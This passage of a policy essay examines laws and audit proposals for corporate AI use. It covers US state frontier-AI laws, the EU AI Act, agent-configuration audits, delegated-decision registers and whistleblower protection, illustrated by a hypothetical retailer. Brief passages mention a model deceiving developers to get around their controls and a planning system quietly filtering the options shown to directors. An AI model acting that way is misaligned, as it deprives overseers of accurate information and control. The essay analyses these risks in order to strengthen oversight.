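California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with similar aims. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in November 2026 that New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

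Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, and the law firm Morrison Foerster says it is the first state law to do so. The audits are the most important difference from the New York and California laws, under which officials mostly depend on developers to notice and report incidents, though New York's officials will hear about them sooner than California's.

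None of the three laws makes a developer's customers explain how they reach their decisions, and all three are about severe harm. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Developers must report when a model deceives them to get around their controls, if this materially increases such a risk. A supplier ranking that sends sofas through the wrong freight network would fall far below that threshold.

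It is reasonable to start with developers because there are few of them, and a hidden bias in one frontier model could affect thousands of customers at once. Developers can also examine a model's internals, while most customers cannot. But the retailer would benefit only if it could see the audit results. Illinois or another state could require developers to give business customers a summary of each audit, including what the auditor tested and which version of the model. The summary would not cover anything a software vendor added later, so the retailer would still have to ask the vendor about those additions.

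### What the EU asks of companies that use AI

The European Union's AI Act (2024) also applies to companies that use AI but don't develop it. However, its strictest duties for them cover a limited list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and managing workers, judging people's creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance.

Under the Act, a company that uses a high-risk system must follow the developer's instructions, monitor how the system performs, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months. An employer must tell workers before using such a system on them. The Act also warns about "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which is the problem in the routine approval case.

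The Act originally applied these duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for the uses on the list.

The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include corporate strategy. If the retailer operated in Europe, its software for screening job applicants would be high-risk, but its planning system, stock agent and supplier rankings would not. Many people would lose their jobs under the plan to close forty stores, but the Act's rules on managing workers probably would not apply, because the system chose stores and not employees.

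Two details of the Act would matter if a legislator extended its approach to strategy. The first is an exemption for systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision, for example because they only perform a preparatory task. A test based on influence is better than one based on who signed the decision. But a vendor could claim the exemption in the filtered options case, because the planning system's work was preparatory. That work mattered more than the directors' vote because it determined which plans they could choose from.

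The Act's rule on changes of purpose would be more useful. If a company changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, the company takes on the duties of the system's provider. That gives companies a strong reason to watch for role drift. A retailer whose document-summarizing tool gradually began to rank job applicants could have to complete much more paperwork than it expected.

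The Act exists mainly to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, which is a good argument against extending it to business strategy. A regulator has little reason to supervise a retailer's lawful decision to sell fewer sofas in small towns, and the retailer's shareholders can replace its directors. But shareholders can only use that power well if someone inside the company can tell them how it makes its decisions. Most proposals for companies that use AI therefore try to inform the board first.

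### Auditing whoever configures the agents

Shariff argues that whoever configures an AI agent has power over it, so a company should track that control as carefully as it tracks who may approve a large payment. For each agent, the company would record who sets or approves the agent's objective, who decides what the agent may do, and who controls the data the agent consults to learn its permissions.

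Companies could easily overlook changes to the data an agent reads. If the retailer's stock agent reads each store's minimum stock from a spreadsheet, anyone who can edit the spreadsheet can change where the furniture goes, and the log of changes to the agent's settings would not record the edit.

Shariff recommends that a board risk committee, internal audit or an outside firm examine these arrangements, because the technology department often designs the agents and benefits from a lack of scrutiny. This would limit the power of chief information officers. Shariff admits to a professional interest in holding such a job, so the recommendation is somewhat more credible because it goes against that interest.

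The framework also proposes comparing authority on paper with authority in practice. An auditor takes a sample of past decisions, uses emails, records and workflow logs to work out who actually determined each one, and compares that person with the approver named in the company's policies. Shariff designed the comparison to find influential people, but an auditor could extend it to AI.

Suppose an auditor examines 50 decisions that the retailer's head of merchandising approved. The final choice first appeared in the planning system's output in 31 of them, in a memo from her staff in 12, and in her own notes in 7. The auditor would then know which decisions to use for a blind test. The system's influence rate is not necessarily 62%, because she might have made many of the same choices without it.

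Three people would have to confirm the result before the company used it. Someone from the business would check that the policies were current, and an engineer would check that the logs were complete. Someone from compliance, risk or audit would check that the planned use of the result was proportionate to the stakes. The engineer might find that managers had approved some decisions by phone and logged them a week later, which could make the planning system's output wrongly appear to have come first.

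This kind of audit would be most useful in the accumulated decisions case, where it would show that each transfer had a size limit but the total did not. It could also catch an insider who edited the planning system's instructions to favor online sales.

The framework's obvious weakness is that it is untested, and Shariff suggests starting with one type of decision in one organization. Vendors also configure much of the software companies use, so the retailer could not say who chose the weights in its supplier rankings. But discovering this would be useful, because the board would learn that nobody at the retailer had chosen the criteria.

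### A register of delegated decisions

A functional continuity review, which checks whether a system still does the job the company approved, needs a list of systems and the decisions they shape. Some companies may keep one voluntarily, but a stronger reform would require large companies to keep a register of delegated decisions, including standing permissions such as the one that lets the stock agent move furniture.

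Britain's central government has a similar public register, in which departments are supposed to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. In November 2024 the Guardian reported that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since the government said earlier that year that the register would become mandatory. The government published more records soon afterward. This suggests that organizations do not reliably fill in a mandatory register, at least until someone checks it.

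An auditor could estimate how many delegated decisions are missing from the register by making a second list from a different source, such as software invoices and access logs. Suppose the retailer's register contains 40 delegated decisions and the auditor finds 30, of which 20 are also in the register. The register contains two thirds of the decisions the auditor found. If it contains the same share of all delegated decisions, there are about 60 in total (40 × 30 / 20), and about 20 are missing from the register.

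The estimate assumes that the two lists miss different things for unrelated reasons. A planner who asks a chatbot for ideas on a personal phone would probably appear on neither list, so the true number could be higher.

Companies would object strongly to publishing the whole register, because it would show competitors how they operate. It would be enough to let directors and auditors read it and to tell investors how many entries it has and how many an auditor tested. That would reveal less to the public, but quiet steering is primarily a problem for the board.

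In the filtered options case, an accurate entry would show that the planning system drafts the options and selects three, so a director could ask about the others. An entry that read only "supports planning" would be useless. The register would also list the supplier-ranking software, but it would not reveal the bias toward the freight network unless the retailer recorded the vendor's financial interests.

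### Making an executive answerable

COSO's guidance already recommends a named owner for each AI system, but that person answers only to the company. A legal duty would let a regulator hold an executive responsible as well.

Britain has used this approach in banking since 2016. Banks must name a senior manager for each important area, and regulators can punish a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach there. An executive can be answerable even for technology that another company built. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620 after a failed move to a new computer system in 2018 locked many customers out of their accounts. The regulator found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank properly managed and supervised its main supplier.

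If the retailer's head of supply chain were accountable for the stock agent, she would have good reason to ask for total changes by type of town as well as individual transfers. Naming a responsible executive would help least in the case of the concealed aim, because the head of purchasing could take every reasonable step and still not find the bias.

Critics would worry that companies will name someone to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person a "moral crumple zone" when they are held responsible for an automated system they had little power to control. Fear of blame could even increase quiet steering, because it strengthens the incentive to defer that Niu describes.

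A rule could make the executive responsible for giving reviewers enough time and information, letting them refuse, acting on warnings and running the agreed tests. It would not punish her if a reasonable plan failed. She would also need the power to suspend the system, or the critics would be right. The TSB case is encouraging because the regulator looked at how Abarca supervised the supplier, not just at the system's failure.

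### Protecting staff who report empty reviews

The people who perform a review are the most likely to know that it has become a formality. Former employees were among ProPublica's sources on Cigna's bulk refusals, for example. At the retailer, a range manager knows whether she opens the analysis, and a planner may know that eight plans never reached the board.

US law might not protect either of them if they spoke up. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud or violations of securities rules. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers or violations of that law. Senator Charles Grassley's May 2025 bill would protect people who report violations of federal law involving AI, or serious AI dangers to public safety, public health or national security. Neither the two laws nor the bill would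 cover a report that a recommendation to drop solid wood tables was approved without being read.

A new rule could protect anyone who reports that a human review the company relies on no longer meaningfully takes place. It would help most in the routine approval case, and it could help in the filtered options case if a planner thought the missing plans were important. It would help less in the accumulated decisions case, where no one reviews anything, or in the concealed aim case, where the buyers do not know about the bias.

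Better disclosure could strengthen existing whistleblower protection. If the retailer told investors that people review every important AI recommendation, a manager who reported that this was false would be reporting that investors may have been misled, and Sarbanes-Oxley might protect her. Companies might respond by promising less, but investors could notice that.

Employers could reasonably object that "meaningful" is vague and that an employee facing dismissal might use such a report to protect their job. The rule could limit these problems by requiring specific facts, such as review times or a manager's instructions, which the company could check against its logs.

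A more awkward problem is that many of these employees would be admitting their own failures. The range manager who reports that nobody reads the analysis has not read it either. Even if she were protected from retaliation for reporting, she could still be disciplined for doing her job badly, so a company that wants such reports would have to promise not to punish people for what they admit.

A board or auditor could also survey managers in a way that conceals individual answers. Suppose 60 managers each flip a coin in private. Those who get heads answer yes, and the rest answer truthfully whether they approved an AI recommendation last month without examining it. Nobody can tell why a particular manager answered yes. If 42 of them do, about 30 did so because of the coin. The remaining 12 come from the 30 or so who answered truthfully, which suggests that about 40% of managers approved a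 recommendation without examining it.

With only 60 managers, the true figure could plausibly be from about 17% to 63%. Even 17% would be worth knowing if the company had told investors that people review every recommendation.
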